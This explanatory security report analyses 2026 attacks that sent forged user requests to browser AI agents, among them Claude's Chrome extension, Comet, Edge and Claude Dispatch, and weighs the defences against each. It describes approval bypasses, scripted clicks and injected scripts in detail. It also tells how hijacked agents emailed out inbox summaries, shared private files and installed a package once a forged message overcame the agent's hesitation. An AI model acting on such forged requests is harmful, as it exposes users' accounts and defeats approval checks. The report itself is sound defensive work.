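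Claude's users now see fewer of these questions by default. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the side panel starts in "Automatically approve" mode, in which Claude pauses only when something needs the user's approval. The classifier now decides whether to allow most actions, whereas in "Ask before acting" the user decided by approving the plan.

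## 2026: the repairs and the attacks that remained possible

Anthropic and Arkose Labs closed the ShadowPrompt route in January and February 2026. Later that year, researchers found other ways to send Claude requests that the user had not made. These attacks all require a malicious extension in the victim's browser, whereas ShadowPrompt required only a visit to a web page.

### Two repairs, five weeks apart

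Anthropic released its repair on 15 January, 20 days after Yomtov's report. From then on, the extension acted on a message only if its origin was exactly `https://claude.ai`. Yomtov tried his attack again three days later and got the error "Untrusted origin". Koi Security advises users to check that they have version 1.0.41 or later.

Judging by the error, Anthropic probably put the check in the extension's listener. If it had only shortened the list in the manifest, Chrome would not have delivered Yomtov's message, and the extension could not have answered it. The manifest may therefore still have listed the subdomains.

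Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because the new check protected only people who had the new version. Chrome normally updates extensions by itself, but some companies hold updates back to test them, and a computer that has been off for a month still has the old version when it starts. Older versions accepted prompts from every subdomain, and the vulnerable CAPTCHA page was still online at `a-cdn.claude.ai`. Removing the page would protect those users even without the update.

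The page contained Arkose's code, so Yomtov reported the XSS flaw to Arkose on 3 February. Arkose confirmed it within a day and blocked the page's address on 19 February. Yomtov retested everything on 24 February and found both problems fixed.

Koi's timeline shows no contact with Arkose during the 39 days after the report to Anthropic. Once Arkose knew about the problem, it took 16 days to remove the page. At that speed, Arkose could have removed it by about 11 January if it had been told in December. That would have stopped Yomtov's attack for everyone before the new extension was ready.

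The two repairs protect against different things:

| Source of the hostile script | Extension with the exact check | Older extension |
|---|---|---|
| The old CAPTCHA page | The check rejects the message | Safe since 19 February, because the page is gone |
| A new XSS flaw on another `claude.ai` subdomain | The check rejects the message | Still vulnerable |
| A page on `https://claude.ai` itself | The check accepts the message | Still vulnerable |

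The attack became public on 26 March 2026, a month after the last test. TechRadar's *No clicks, no permission prompts. Just visit a page* repeated Koi's broadest claim in its headline but also reported that Anthropic had already fixed the extension.

Koi's report gives no CVE number, the identifier security teams use to look up a known flaw, and there is no sign that anyone assigned one. The flaw in OpenAI's Atlas got one only in June 2026, eight months after the repair. Many companies use software that checks the programs on their computers against the public list of CVEs. If the flaw in Claude's extension is not on the list, such software cannot flag an old copy, and an administrator would have to learn about version 1.0.41 from the news.

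### ClaudeBleed: a script from another extension

The exact check confirms that a message came from a page on `https://claude.ai`, but not who wrote the script that sent it. On 27 April 2026 the browser-security company LayerX told Anthropic that another extension could supply the script. The flaw became known as ClaudeBleed, as SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* reports.

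Chrome normally runs an extension's content scripts in an environment of their own. A script there can read and change the page, but Chrome labels its messages with the ID of the extension that sent them. An extension can also ask Chrome to run a script in the page's main environment, where it mixes with the website's own code. LayerX used this option:

1. The user installed LayerX's test extension, which had a script for pages on `claude.ai`.
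2. When the user opened `claude.ai`, Chrome ran the script in the page's main environment.
3. The script sent Claude's extension an `onboarding_task` message with a prompt. Yomtov had used the same message four months earlier.
4. Claude's extension saw the origin `https://claude.ai`, accepted the message and passed the prompt to Claude.

The origin check in the fourth step gave a correct result, but Chrome cannot distinguish an injected script's messages from the page's own. Skenderovic raised this limit on Google's forum.

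LayerX demonstrated more than Koi had. Its extension made Claude take source code from a private GitHub repository, share a Google Drive file with an outsider and send an email. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. LayerX also reported that it could bypass the Claude extension's approval steps and some of Claude's refusals.

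The script could not see the side panel where Claude worked, because the panel belongs to the extension, not the page. LayerX had to judge whether a request had succeeded from its results, such as the arrival of an email. It did not publish how often requests succeeded.

### What the malicious extension adds

LayerX stresses that its test extension declared no permissions. The permissions list in its manifest was empty, but an extension must still name the websites on which its content scripts run. Chrome normally warns the user at installation that the extension can read and change data on those sites. A careful user would therefore have seen that the extension wanted access to `claude.ai`.

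The warning would not have mentioned Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub, yet the extension reached all three through Claude. LayerX is right to call this a gain in privileges. The gain is smaller for an extension that already has access to every website, as many ad blockers do, because it can read an open Gmail page without Claude. Its author might still use Claude to avoid programming each step.

Getting people to install a malicious extension is a real obstacle, but attackers have done it before. Zargarov's *AiFrame* describes 30 Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants and together had more than 260,000 users. Several carried the "Featured" label in Google's store. The extensions loaded much of their functionality from a remote server, so their operators could change it after Google had reviewed the code. Zargarov found that the extension she analysed could copy the text of pages the user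 was viewing, but she reports no attack on Claude's extension. Her research originally came from LayerX, which sold companies protection from such threats and has since been bought by Akamai.

ClaudeBleed could reach only people who had installed the malicious extension, but the attacker could try again whenever those people opened `claude.ai`. ShadowPrompt could reach anyone who visited a hostile page with Claude's extension installed, and each further attempt required another visit.

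### Anthropic's reply and version 1.0.70

Anthropic told LayerX on 28 April that its report was a duplicate of an earlier one. Anthropic said it had already prepared a fix that "removes the affected message handler", the code that received the message.

Removing that code would have been a thorough repair, because the extension would then have ignored forged messages of that kind. But according to LayerX, the code was still in version 1.0.70, which Anthropic released on 6 May. Anthropic had instead added steps in the side panel that required the user's approval before Claude opened, used or summarised a page.

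LayerX objected that the extension still trusted every script on `claude.ai`. Users in "Act without asking" mode never saw the new questions, so the old attack still worked on them. LayerX also reported a way to bypass the questions for users in "Ask before acting" mode. In LayerX's video, the test extension gets version 1.0.70 to open a Google Drive file named "Top Secret" and share it with an outsider.

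The video supports LayerX's conclusion that the update was incomplete. LayerX also demanded that Anthropic check who is running the script, which is harder because Chrome does not supply that information. Anthropic next took the easier step of reducing what a message could request.

### Nine fixed tasks

LayerX could still send any text to version 1.0.70 of the extension. Later that month, a page could only choose from nine tasks whose wording was built into the extension. Manifold Security examined this design in version 1.0.72 and reported two problems with it on 21 May, so Anthropic probably introduced the limit in the two weeks before that date.

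The Hacker News lists the nine tasks:

- three practice tasks for new users;
- one each for DoorDash, which delivers food, Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records, and Zillow, which lists property;
- one each for Gmail, Google Calendar and the user's latest Google Doc, including its comments.

A page now sent only a task's ID, and the extension looked up the wording in a list. This stopped ClaudeBleed as LayerX demonstrated it, because the list had no task for sharing a file with an outsider.

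### A click that no user made

An attacker could still start one of the nine tasks. On `claude.ai`, Claude's extension runs a content script that waits for the user to click a particular onboarding button. The script then reads the task's ID from the button and opens the side panel with the matching prompt.

Scripts can produce clicks too, so browsers give every click an `isTrusted` property, which is true if the user clicked and false if a script did. Manifold found that Claude's extension did not check this property. A script from another extension could add a suitable button to the page and click it, and Claude's extension would treat the click as the user's.

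Unlike ClaudeBleed, this trick doesn't require a script to run in the page's main environment, because content scripts in their separate environment can also add buttons and click them.

Manifold demonstrated the click by typing six lines of code into the browser's developer console on `claude.ai`. The log recorded the click as untrusted, but the side panel opened anyway. A real attacker would need a malicious extension or another way to run a script on `claude.ai`. The choice of language model made no difference, because the mistake was in the extension that opened the panel.

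In "Ask before acting" mode, then the default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in this mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode, where the task ran immediately.

These scores seem high for what Manifold showed. Anthropic wrote the prompts, and Claude's answer appears in the side panel, which LayerX's script could not read. An attacker who starts the Gmail task does not automatically receive the victim's mail. The attack is probably more dangerous when combined with indirect prompt injection, since the attacker could choose when Claude reads an inbox that contains a hostile email. The Hacker News does not describe a test of this.

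The scripted click is a confused deputy problem, because the extension treats a script's click as the user's. Manifold classified the click itself as indirect prompt injection, but it doesn't fit the usual sense of that term because the model receives no text from the attacker.

### Why Anthropic closed Manifold's reports

Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's two reports on 22 May and later closed both. It said it was already tracking the cause of the scripted click under the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix".

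Manifold's other report described a setting that let the side panel start without its approval steps. Anthropic classed the report as informative, meaning useful but not a vulnerability, because only the extension used the setting, and only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. According to The Hacker News, an outsider could not reach the setting directly, but a future flaw might change this.

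Companies routinely close a report if they are already working on the same problem, but Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June, and the code did not change. On 7 July, Manifold compared version 1.0.80 with 1.0.72 and found the relevant parts byte-for-byte identical. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 itself, checked all 90 of its JavaScript files and reached the same result. By 14 July, Anthropic had published no patch, advisory or public response.

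Anthropic may have planned a further repair or decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. The case for accepting it is that an extension with access to `claude.ai` can already read the user's conversations there, and that the approval step limited what a scripted click could do. But Manifold says that one line of code would make the extension ignore such clicks.

### BragJack: five assistants and their trusted pages

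In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security, which sells protection for computers, showed that the same approach worked on other assistants. His BragJack attacks targeted Gemini Live in Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude's extension. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), no one has seen such attacks outside the researchers' tests.

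Forever Security calls the language model on the company's servers the "brain" of each assistant and the part in the browser its "body". The body accepts commands from a trusted web page, such as `gemini.google.com` in Chrome, so an attacker who can run code in that page can also send it commands.

Hacktron had got its code into such a page through XSS. Weizman's extension injected code through two permissions that ad blockers also use, one to change web pages and the other, `declarativeNetRequest`, to block or alter the browser's network requests. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* explains that, in Chrome, the extension weakened the Gemini page's protections and took over a script the page loaded. The attack therefore did not require an XSS flaw in the trusted page.

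The Hacker News gives these results:

| Product | What the attacker could use | CVE and score | Repair | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Local files, screenshots, camera and microphone, but not the agent | CVE-2026-0628, 8.8 | Version 143.0.7499.192, January 2026 | $7,000 |
| Comet | The agent, local files, screenshots and browsing history | None | No version given | $7,000 |
| Edge | The agent | CVE-2026-55945, 4.2 | Version 150.0.4078.48, July 2026 | $5,000 |
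| Opera Neon | The agent | None | No version given | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | The agent | None | No version given | $600 |

Weizman had already published the Chrome attack in March under the name GlicJack. The score of 8.8 comes from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The Edge attack relied on a race condition, a flaw that depends on timing. Weizman had to send his prompt as the agent switched between its "Think" and "Do" modes.

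The CVE numbers and the repairs by Google and Microsoft confirm that the problems in Chrome and Edge were real. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account, although the bounties it reports suggest that the makers accepted the findings. The lack of a CVE number does not mean that a flaw was minor, since Comet has none and the researchers considered it the worst case.

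### The test domain that Comet still trusted

Comet's built-in extension accepted commands from several Perplexity domains. One of them, `testing.perplexity.com`, had weaker protections than the main site, according to the Russian computer-security magazine Xakep. The wildcard for `perplexity.ai` that Hacktron had found did not cover this `.com` domain, so Perplexity must have allowed it through another entry.

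The test domain redirected visitors to the main site, so someone who typed in its address would not have noticed anything unusual. Weizman's extension removed the redirect and put its own script into the page that then loaded. Comet accepted the script's commands because they came from a domain on its list.

A redirect keeps visitors away from a domain but doesn't stop the browser from trusting it. Perplexity would have had to remove the domain from Comet's list of trusted domains to do that. Guardio had found a similar problem in Opera's My Flow, where a page Opera had forgotten still had access to a privileged extension.

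In Weizman's demonstration, the hijacked agent opened the victim's mailbox, summarised the last five emails and sent the summary to another address. Hacktron's written task in 2025 had probably only changed a username. Weizman's result is therefore better evidence that Comet's agent would carry out a forged request even if it seriously harmed the user.

Weizman's attack, however, required the victim to have a malicious extension, while Hacktron's only required the victim to open a link. The extension was necessary because an ordinary website cannot switch off another site's redirect. To attack remotely through the test domain, an attacker would have needed a page on that domain that loaded without the redirect and had an XSS flaw, and Weizman's attack involved no such page.

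Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* claims that all five attacks used domains that the makers should have removed after internal testing. That does not fit Chrome, where the trusted page was the one Gemini runs on. Google could not delete that page, though deleting old domains would have blocked Weizman's route into Comet.

### Prompt forcing

Weizman calls his technique "prompt forcing". The attacker takes control of the channel that carries the user's requests and sends the agent a forged user message. In *ThisBash Escape*, he adds that the attacker reads the agent's replies and can answer them, for example to reassure an agent that hesitates.

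Koi's published code sent Claude a single prompt and did not read the answer. LayerX could send further messages but could not see Claude's replies.

A model's refusal is a less useful defence when the attacker can read it and reply. A refusal ends an attack limited to one message, but an attacker who can reply can give a false explanation or split the task into smaller requests. Real users may also explain themselves or split up a task when an assistant is too cautious, and the model has no independent way to check whether an explanation is true.

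### Claude's extension after BragJack

According to a September security bulletin (Ankura, 2026), Weizman reached Claude's extension through a trusted marketing page that could pass prompts to the side panel. Clubic instead reports that a leftover marketing page was part of the Edge attack. Both products may have had such a page, or one account may have confused the two products.

The published accounts give no date for Weizman's test of Claude. If he ran it after May, the marketing page was a second route that the limit of nine tasks did not block. If he ran it earlier, the limit may already have closed that route. Ankura reports that the makers have patched the flaws, so the route was probably closed by late September.

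It is less clear whether Anthropic has dealt with Manifold's scripted click, because nobody appears to have published a check of that code since July. Anthropic has since changed the extension's default mode to "Automatically approve", in which Claude asks fewer questions. If the extension still accepts scripted clicks, an attacker's task might now get further before the user has to approve anything.

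### From claude.ai to the desktop

On 4 November 2026, Weizman published an attack that involves Dispatch rather than Claude's Chrome extension. Dispatch lets users send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can work with files and run commands on a computer.

Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted requests from an ordinary logged-in session on `claude.ai`, although the website showed no link to Dispatch. A malicious extension able to run a script on `claude.ai` could therefore open Dispatch and give Claude Desktop a task in the user's name. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the user also had to be signed in to both the website and the desktop program, Dispatch had to be on, and the computer had to be awake with the program open.

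In the test, Weizman's script sent Claude four prompts to install a package, a bundle of code that programmers download from a public collection. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar. A follow-up message written as if by the user got Claude to continue, and the approval steps did not stop the installation. The package then opened the calculator, as Ormandy's attack on WebEx had done in 2017.

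Browsers confine web pages and extensions so that hostile code in them cannot run programs on the computer. Weizman's script stayed within that confinement and had Claude Desktop, which has the necessary rights, run the program. Hacktron had looked for a way to start programs from Comet and Atlas but found none.

The origin check that Anthropic added in January does not cover this attack, because it protects the Chrome extension's message interface and the script used the website's own connection to Dispatch. An XSS flaw on `https://claude.ai` itself would presumably have given an attacker the same access without a malicious extension. Nobody has reported such an attack.

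Weizman warns that a malicious extension on someone's home computer could use Dispatch to run code on their work laptop if the same Claude account is signed in on both. Forever Security says it has seen personal accounts with Dispatch switched on at its customers' workplaces. The scenario is plausible, since Dispatch exists to connect devices, but the test used a single computer. There are no reports of real attacks.

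### Whether Dispatch is gone

Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted the report as valid five days later, then closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found itself. The researchers say Anthropic told them on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch and was aiming to do so by the end of the month.

Dispatch was still available in early November. The Hacker News found that Anthropic's help page, updated about a week before, did not mention a retirement. According to the page, Dispatch was closed to new users, but existing users on some paid plans "can keep using it for now". Weizman wrote on 4 November that the flaw was still exploitable.

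Even a complete retirement might not remove the problem. Weizman says the same attack works on two other Anthropic features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, because they also let the website direct an agent on the user's computer. He has not published a test of either feature, but he has announced a second article.

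## Defences at each step of the attack

Companies can interrupt these attacks at the subdomain, the vulnerable page, the message interface or the assistant. The measures for the subdomain and the page are ordinary web security and would be worth taking even on a site unrelated to AI.

### On the subdomain

A company can keep vendors' code off its main domain. If Anthropic had put the CAPTCHA on a dedicated domain, the extension's wildcard would not have covered it. A company that does this loses the advantages of a subdomain, such as faster loading and less trouble with ad blockers. It can also move its own minor sites, such as a forum, to separate domains, but sites that share login cookies with the main domain are harder to move.

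Removing old releases would also have stopped ShadowPrompt, and Koi reports that Arkose has since blocked the vulnerable one. Before a vendor blocks a release, it has to find out which customers still load it, because blocking it will break their pages. Removing old releases doesn't fix flaws in current pages, such as the logout page in the Comet attack and the forum in the Atlas attack, which were both in normal use as far as Hacktron's reports show.

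The owner of a page can also restrict which websites may embed it. The server sends a header, an instruction to the browser that accompanies the page:

```
Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors https://claude.ai
```

If the old CAPTCHA page had sent this header, the browser would have refused to load the page in an iframe on `example.org`. An older header, `X-Frame-Options`, can only forbid embedding entirely or allow it within one origin, so it does not suit a CAPTCHA on `a-cdn.claude.ai` that a page on `claude.ai` has to embed. In June, security researcher Scott Helme scanned the million most popular websites and found `X-Frame-Options` on 327,918 of them (Helme, 2026), but this count does not show whether forgotten pages on their subdomains send it too.

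An attacker can sometimes get around `frame-ancestors` by opening the page in a new window, because a page can also send messages to a window it has opened. This might have worked against the old CAPTCHA component, which accepted messages from any sender. But browsers usually block new windows until the user clicks something, and the user would have seen the new window. A second header, `Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy`, can cut the connection between the two windows.

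If the component had checked `event.origin`, the attack would have failed whether the attacker used an iframe or a window. The vendor's server could write each customer's permitted origins into the page before sending it. Taking the list from the page's address would not help, because the attacker chooses that address.

### In the page

The CAPTCHA component displayed outside text as HTML without removing code from it. A sanitiser removes the code and keeps harmless formatting. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) recommends a sanitising function, `setHTML`, that is built into Firefox 148:

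```
heading.innerHTML = text;   // can run code hidden in the text
heading.setHTML(text);      // removes the code first
```

Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API*, an undated record of browser support, shows that Firefox added the function in February 2026. It lists no support in Chrome, Edge or Safari, though those browsers may have added it since. For browsers without it, developers can use a library such as DOMPurify. A sanitiser takes little effort to use, but developers have to remember it everywhere the page displays outside text as HTML.

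Defences that act on HTML would not have repaired Comet's logout page, because the page passed the browser an address instead. Rejecting any address that contains `javascript:` would not have been enough either, because browsers ignore a line break in the middle of the word, but a simple text search does not. *One-Click UXSS in Perplexity Comet*, Pedhapati and sudi's Hacktron report on the attack, includes a link that would have passed the check this way. A safer method is to parse the address with the browser's own URL parser and accept only `https:` and a short list of hosts.

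Developers can miss a sink, so browsers also offer two protections that cover a whole page. The first is a content security policy (CSP), sent in the same header as `frame-ancestors`. In a strict policy, the server chooses a new random value for each visit, called a nonce, and puts it in the header and in its own script tags:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-4fT9xQ'
```

The browser then runs a script tag only if it carries this value. It also refuses `javascript:` addresses and inline code, such as the code an attacker attaches to a broken image. DOM-based XSS can still get past a nonce by misusing code already on the page, as Website Spec, a guide for web developers, warns. However, Koi's published example and Hacktron's link for Comet both used inline code, which a strict policy would have blocked.

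Developers have to rewrite pages that depend on inline code before they can use such a policy. Many add `unsafe-inline` instead, which allows inline code again. Helme found a CSP on 170,057 of the top million sites in June 2026, up from 1,365 in August 2015. Report URI (2026), a company that monitors such policies, analysed the same scan and found `unsafe-inline` in 46.8% of the policies and a nonce in 24.7%. The 46.8% figure may overstate the problem, because current browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` for scripts if the same rule has a nonce. The scan did not measure how many attacks the policies stopped.

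The second protection, Trusted Types, is aimed at DOM-based XSS. A site switches it on through its CSP:

```
Content-Security-Policy: require-trusted-types-for 'script'
```

When a site enforces Trusted Types, the browser rejects ordinary text at dangerous sinks such as `innerHTML` and accepts only a special object produced by a function that the site's developers have defined. MDN's *Trusted Types API* explains that this function usually sanitises the text. Developers can then focus their review on a few such functions instead of searching the whole site for sinks, but a function that returns the text unchanged gives no protection. According to Mozilla, a strict policy can permit `setHTML` and block the unsafe methods.

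Under this rule, the old CAPTCHA component would probably have failed with an error when it tried to display the attacker's text. The real puzzle would have failed too, but this matters little because nobody uses that release. On a live site, the main work is replacing or adapting every library that writes plain text to a sink. Trusted Types also blocks `javascript:` addresses by default, so it would have protected Comet's logout page.

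All major browsers now support Trusted Types. URIports' *Beyond script-src* dates support in Chrome and Edge to May 2020 and in Safari to September 2025. In *Intent to ship*, Wang (2025) announced support in Firefox 148, which was released in February 2026. Yet Report URI found the Trusted Types rule in only 318 policies, or 0.2%. Some developers may have been waiting for Firefox, but the work of adapting old code probably deters many more.

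Neither protection controls what a script does once it is running. A CSP can restrict which servers a page contacts, but it has no rule for messages to a browser extension. These protections would not have stopped ClaudeBleed either, because Chrome ran the hostile script for another extension.

### At the message interface

The simplest fix is to replace wildcards with exact origins in both the manifest and the listener. Almost the only drawback is that the maker has to release a new version of the extension if the assistant's web page moves to another host. The extension can also use the `frameId` that Chrome supplies to refuse messages from iframes. That would have blocked the invisible iframe in ShadowPrompt, although an attacker might again have got around it by opening a new window.

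Even if the extension accepts messages from only one exact origin, any hostile script on that origin can still reach it. The maker can limit the damage by refusing free-text prompts from web pages and accepting only a number that identifies a fixed task, as Anthropic did after ClaudeBleed. Each new task then requires an update to the extension, and a page cannot pass on a request in the user's own words.

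A fixed list of commands helps only if each one is safe for a hostile page to use. Comet's `RUN_IDLE_TEST` was a fixed command that returned the contents of any page the attacker named. Atlas had ten fixed tools, one of which revealed sign-in codes. A released browser should not let web pages call a test function like Comet's. For other commands, the developer has to consider both what the command does and what it returns to the caller.

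#### A click from the user

An extension can insist that a real person start a task. If the trigger is a button on a web page, the test takes one line:

```
if (!event.isTrusted) return;
```

Manifold recommended this line, according to The Hacker News (2026). It would have blocked Manifold's scripted click without affecting people who click the button themselves.

The test works only for events that the browser delivers to the extension's own content script. A message sent through `chrome.runtime.sendMessage` has no equivalent property. Adding a field to indicate that the user clicked would not solve this, because a hostile script could add the same field.

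A genuine click also does not prove that the user wanted the task. In clickjacking, an attacker who controls the page can place an invisible onboarding button over a "Play" button. The browser correctly reports that a person clicked, but the person meant to play a video. A button in the extension's side panel is safer because scripts on web pages cannot cover or click it.

Hacktron ran into this kind of barrier in Comet. Its researchers got the agent to open Chrome's extension store and click the install button. The browser then showed its own confirmation outside the web page, which the agent could not click.

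#### Signed and one-time messages

To stop other scripts from imitating its page, LayerX recommends that the extension accept only messages with proof of who sent them, such as a signature. A basic version works like this:

1. The extension and the trusted page share a secret key.
2. The extension sends the page a random number for one-time use.
3. The page computes a signature from the message, the random number and the key.
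4. The extension verifies the signature and then discards the number, so nobody can send the same message again.

A script on another subdomain does not have the key, so this defence could have stopped Hacktron's attacks and ShadowPrompt. The developer would have to make sure the subdomain could not obtain the key or a signature from the main site's server. An exact origin check would also have stopped those attacks, with much less work.

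Neither signing messages nor adding a one-time number helps once hostile script runs in the trusted page. The script can read the key from the page's memory or, if the browser will not reveal the key, call the page's own signing function. It can also change the text just before the page signs it. Keeping the key on the server does not help much, because the script can request a signature over the user's logged-in connection. The one-time number only stops an attacker from reusing an old message, and this attacker can have a new one signed.

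The extension could keep the key in its content script, where other scripts on the page cannot read it. But the content script would still need a trigger for signing a message, normally an event on the page. Manifold's scripted click exploited this kind of trigger in a content script. A signature would make sense if the server signed only tasks that its developers had written in advance, but then most of the protection would come from the fixed list of tasks.

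### In the assistant

If a message gets through, the assistant can still treat it differently from a request the user typed. The listener receives the sender's origin and can pass it on with the text, which takes little effort. The prompt in ShadowPrompt would then have arrived labelled "external request from `a-cdn.claude.ai`". The model might still ignore the label, so the label is more useful to the ordinary program code that controls the browser.

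That code can give externally started tasks fewer powers. An onboarding demo might be allowed to work only in one new tab, with no access to the user's accounts and no ability to send anything to other people. A hostile script could then start the demo but could not use it to read mail. Some useful tasks need those powers, though, including the Gmail task among Anthropic's nine.

The caller must not be able to choose its own permissions. The Hacker News reports that Claude's side panel switched off its approval steps if its URL contained `skipPermissions=true`, and showed a red warning banner only afterwards. Only the extension could set this URL, but Manifold recommended that the panel ignore the setting and always start in the mode that asks for approval first. Anthropic would then need another way to mark the tasks that users want Claude to run unattended. LayerX's method of bypassing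 the approval steps in version 1.0.70 also relied on how the side panel started.

#### One approval for one action

LayerX found that a script could forge the extension's approvals. When Claude asked for confirmation, the script sent "Yes, proceed" repeatedly until Claude continued, even if Claude had asked for a more specific answer. LayerX concluded that the system did not firmly connect an approval with a particular action.

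LayerX recommends tying each approval to a specific action and making it valid only once. Suppose Claude wants to share a file. The extension, not the model, would create a record like this and show it in the side panel:

```
action:     share file
file:       Budget 2027
recipient:  alex@example.org
approval:   one use, expires in two minutes
```

If the user clicks "Approve", the extension carries out this action and deletes the record. Sending to a different recipient would require a new approval. Text in the conversation would never count as approval, so an attacker's "Yes, proceed" would have no effect.

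More confirmation questions mean more interruptions, and people who see many of them tend to approve without reading. Anthropic's "Ask before acting" mode avoids some of these interruptions by having the user approve a whole plan, but if the user approves a forged request by mistake, it can then lead to several actions.

The record also has to describe what the action will do, which is difficult when an assistant works by clicking on web pages. LayerX changed the label of a "Share" button to "Request feedback" and told Claude to click it, and Claude shared the file. An approval prompt reading "Click 'Request feedback'?" would have misled the user too. The extension would have to recognise the sharing function by something other than its label, perhaps by examining the request to Google's server. An attacker with only an XSS flaw on a `claude.ai` subdomain could not have changed the label,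 because that requires a script on the page with the button.

Where the approval button appears also matters. In Weizman's Dispatch attack, the buttons were on the web page his script controlled. The Hacker News reports that the script clicked any "Allow" button once a second, so nobody had to be watching. Tying each approval to one action would not have stopped this, because the script could have approved each action separately.

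### The measures against four attacks

The table considers each measure alone, against the attack as the researchers published it. "Stopped" means the attack would have failed, and "Reduced" means the attacker would have achieved less or needed the user's help. The entries are based on analysis, not tests, although Yomtov confirmed that the exact origin check stopped his attack.

| Measure | Comet (Hacktron) | Atlas (Hacktron) | ShadowPrompt | ClaudeBleed |
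|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate domain for vendors' code and minor sites | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | No effect |
| Removing old versions | No effect | No effect | Stopped | No effect |
| `frame-ancestors` | No effect | Reduced at most | Reduced | No effect |
| Checking `event.origin` | No effect | Stopped | Stopped | No effect |
| Sanitising HTML and checking addresses | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | No effect |
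| Strict CSP | Stopped | Probably stopped | Stopped | No effect |
| Trusted Types | Stopped | Probably stopped | Stopped | No effect |
| Exact origins at the message interface | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | No effect |
| Fixed tasks instead of free text | Reduced | No effect | Reduced | Reduced |
| Click in the assistant's own panel before a task starts | Reduced | No effect | Reduced | Reduced |
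| Signed one-time messages | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | No effect |
| Fewer powers for externally started tasks | Reduced | No effect | Reduced | Reduced |
| A separate approval for each action | Reduced | No effect | Reduced | Reduced |

Separate domains would have stopped the Comet and Atlas attacks only if the makers had moved the `fellowship` site and the forum, so the row includes minor sites.

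`frame-ancestors` would have made ShadowPrompt more visible, because the attacker would have had to open a window. In the Atlas attack, Hacktron sent a message to the forum but did not say whether the forum was loaded in an iframe or a window. If it was a window, `frame-ancestors` would have made no difference. In the Comet attack, the victim opened the vulnerable page directly and the hostile code came from the link, so neither `frame-ancestors` nor an `event.origin` check applied.

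The CSP and Trusted Types entries for Atlas are less certain because Hacktron named the field that contained the attacker's address but not the sink that received it. Both protections cover the likely sinks.

The last few measures would have done nothing in Atlas because the attacker called the browser's tools without starting a task for the agent. OpenAI could have required the user to approve each tool call, but ChatGPT's page used the same tools in normal operation, so the browser would have constantly asked the user for approval. In Comet, these measures would have applied to the written task but not to the direct tool calls. Perplexity would also have had trouble limiting the panel to fixed tasks, because the panel passes on whatever the user has asked for.

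ClaudeBleed is marked "reduced" for fixed tasks because a script could still have started one. No measure in the table would have stopped that attack completely.

### Whether a website should command an agent at all

Security researchers disagree about how much protection better checks can provide. LayerX calls the root cause of ClaudeBleed "insufficient validation" of who may send commands to the extension, and most of its recommendations would strengthen that validation. Weizman argues that a logged-in web session does not show that the user authorised a command on their computer.

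The argument for stricter checks is that they take little effort to add and work well against ordinary websites. Requiring an exact origin match would have stopped three of the four attacks in the table without removing any features. The fourth required a malicious extension, which can do considerable harm even without an AI assistant. Users also have good reasons to want a website to start tasks, for example when they are away from the computer that holds their files.

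Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, writes that two rounds of patches in 2026 brought "no reduction in exposure" because they fixed flaws in the software but did not change the agent's authority. This goes too far, because the attacks on Claude's extension that became known after the January repair required a malicious extension, not just a visit to a website. But Borah is right that an attacker who gets through can still do everything the agent is allowed to do.

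The stronger reason not to rely on checks is that they cannot identify who wrote a script running in a permitted page. ClaudeBleed, BragJack and the attack on Dispatch all used pages that the assistants were supposed to trust. An XSS flaw on `https://claude.ai` itself would let a remote attacker do the same, and a company cannot guarantee that its busiest website will never have such a flaw.

Closing the message interface would not be enough if the user also types requests into a web page. LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* explains that the prompt field of most such assistants is part of the page, so an extension with access to the page can write to it. LayerX demonstrated this with ChatGPT and Gemini. Comet's panel is also a web page. To keep websites from giving commands at all, a maker would have to move the whole conversation into the browser's own interface or into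 an extension. The maker would then have to update the browser or extension whenever it changed the chat, which is slower than updating a website.

Websites can reasonably open the assistant's panel or propose a task, so a ban on all commands from websites seems stricter than necessary. But only checking which site sent a command is too weak for an agent with access to private accounts. Before the agent works in the user's accounts or runs a program, the user should have to approve the task somewhere that no web page or other extension can reach. In Claude's Chrome extension, the side panel could serve this purpose if it always started in a mode that asks the user before acting.

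This is harder for a feature like Dispatch, whose users are often away from the computer where the agent runs. They could confirm tasks in the phone app, where a browser extension cannot click the button. This would have kept Weizman's script from approving its own requests, but someone starting a task from the website would also need their phone, which is less convenient.
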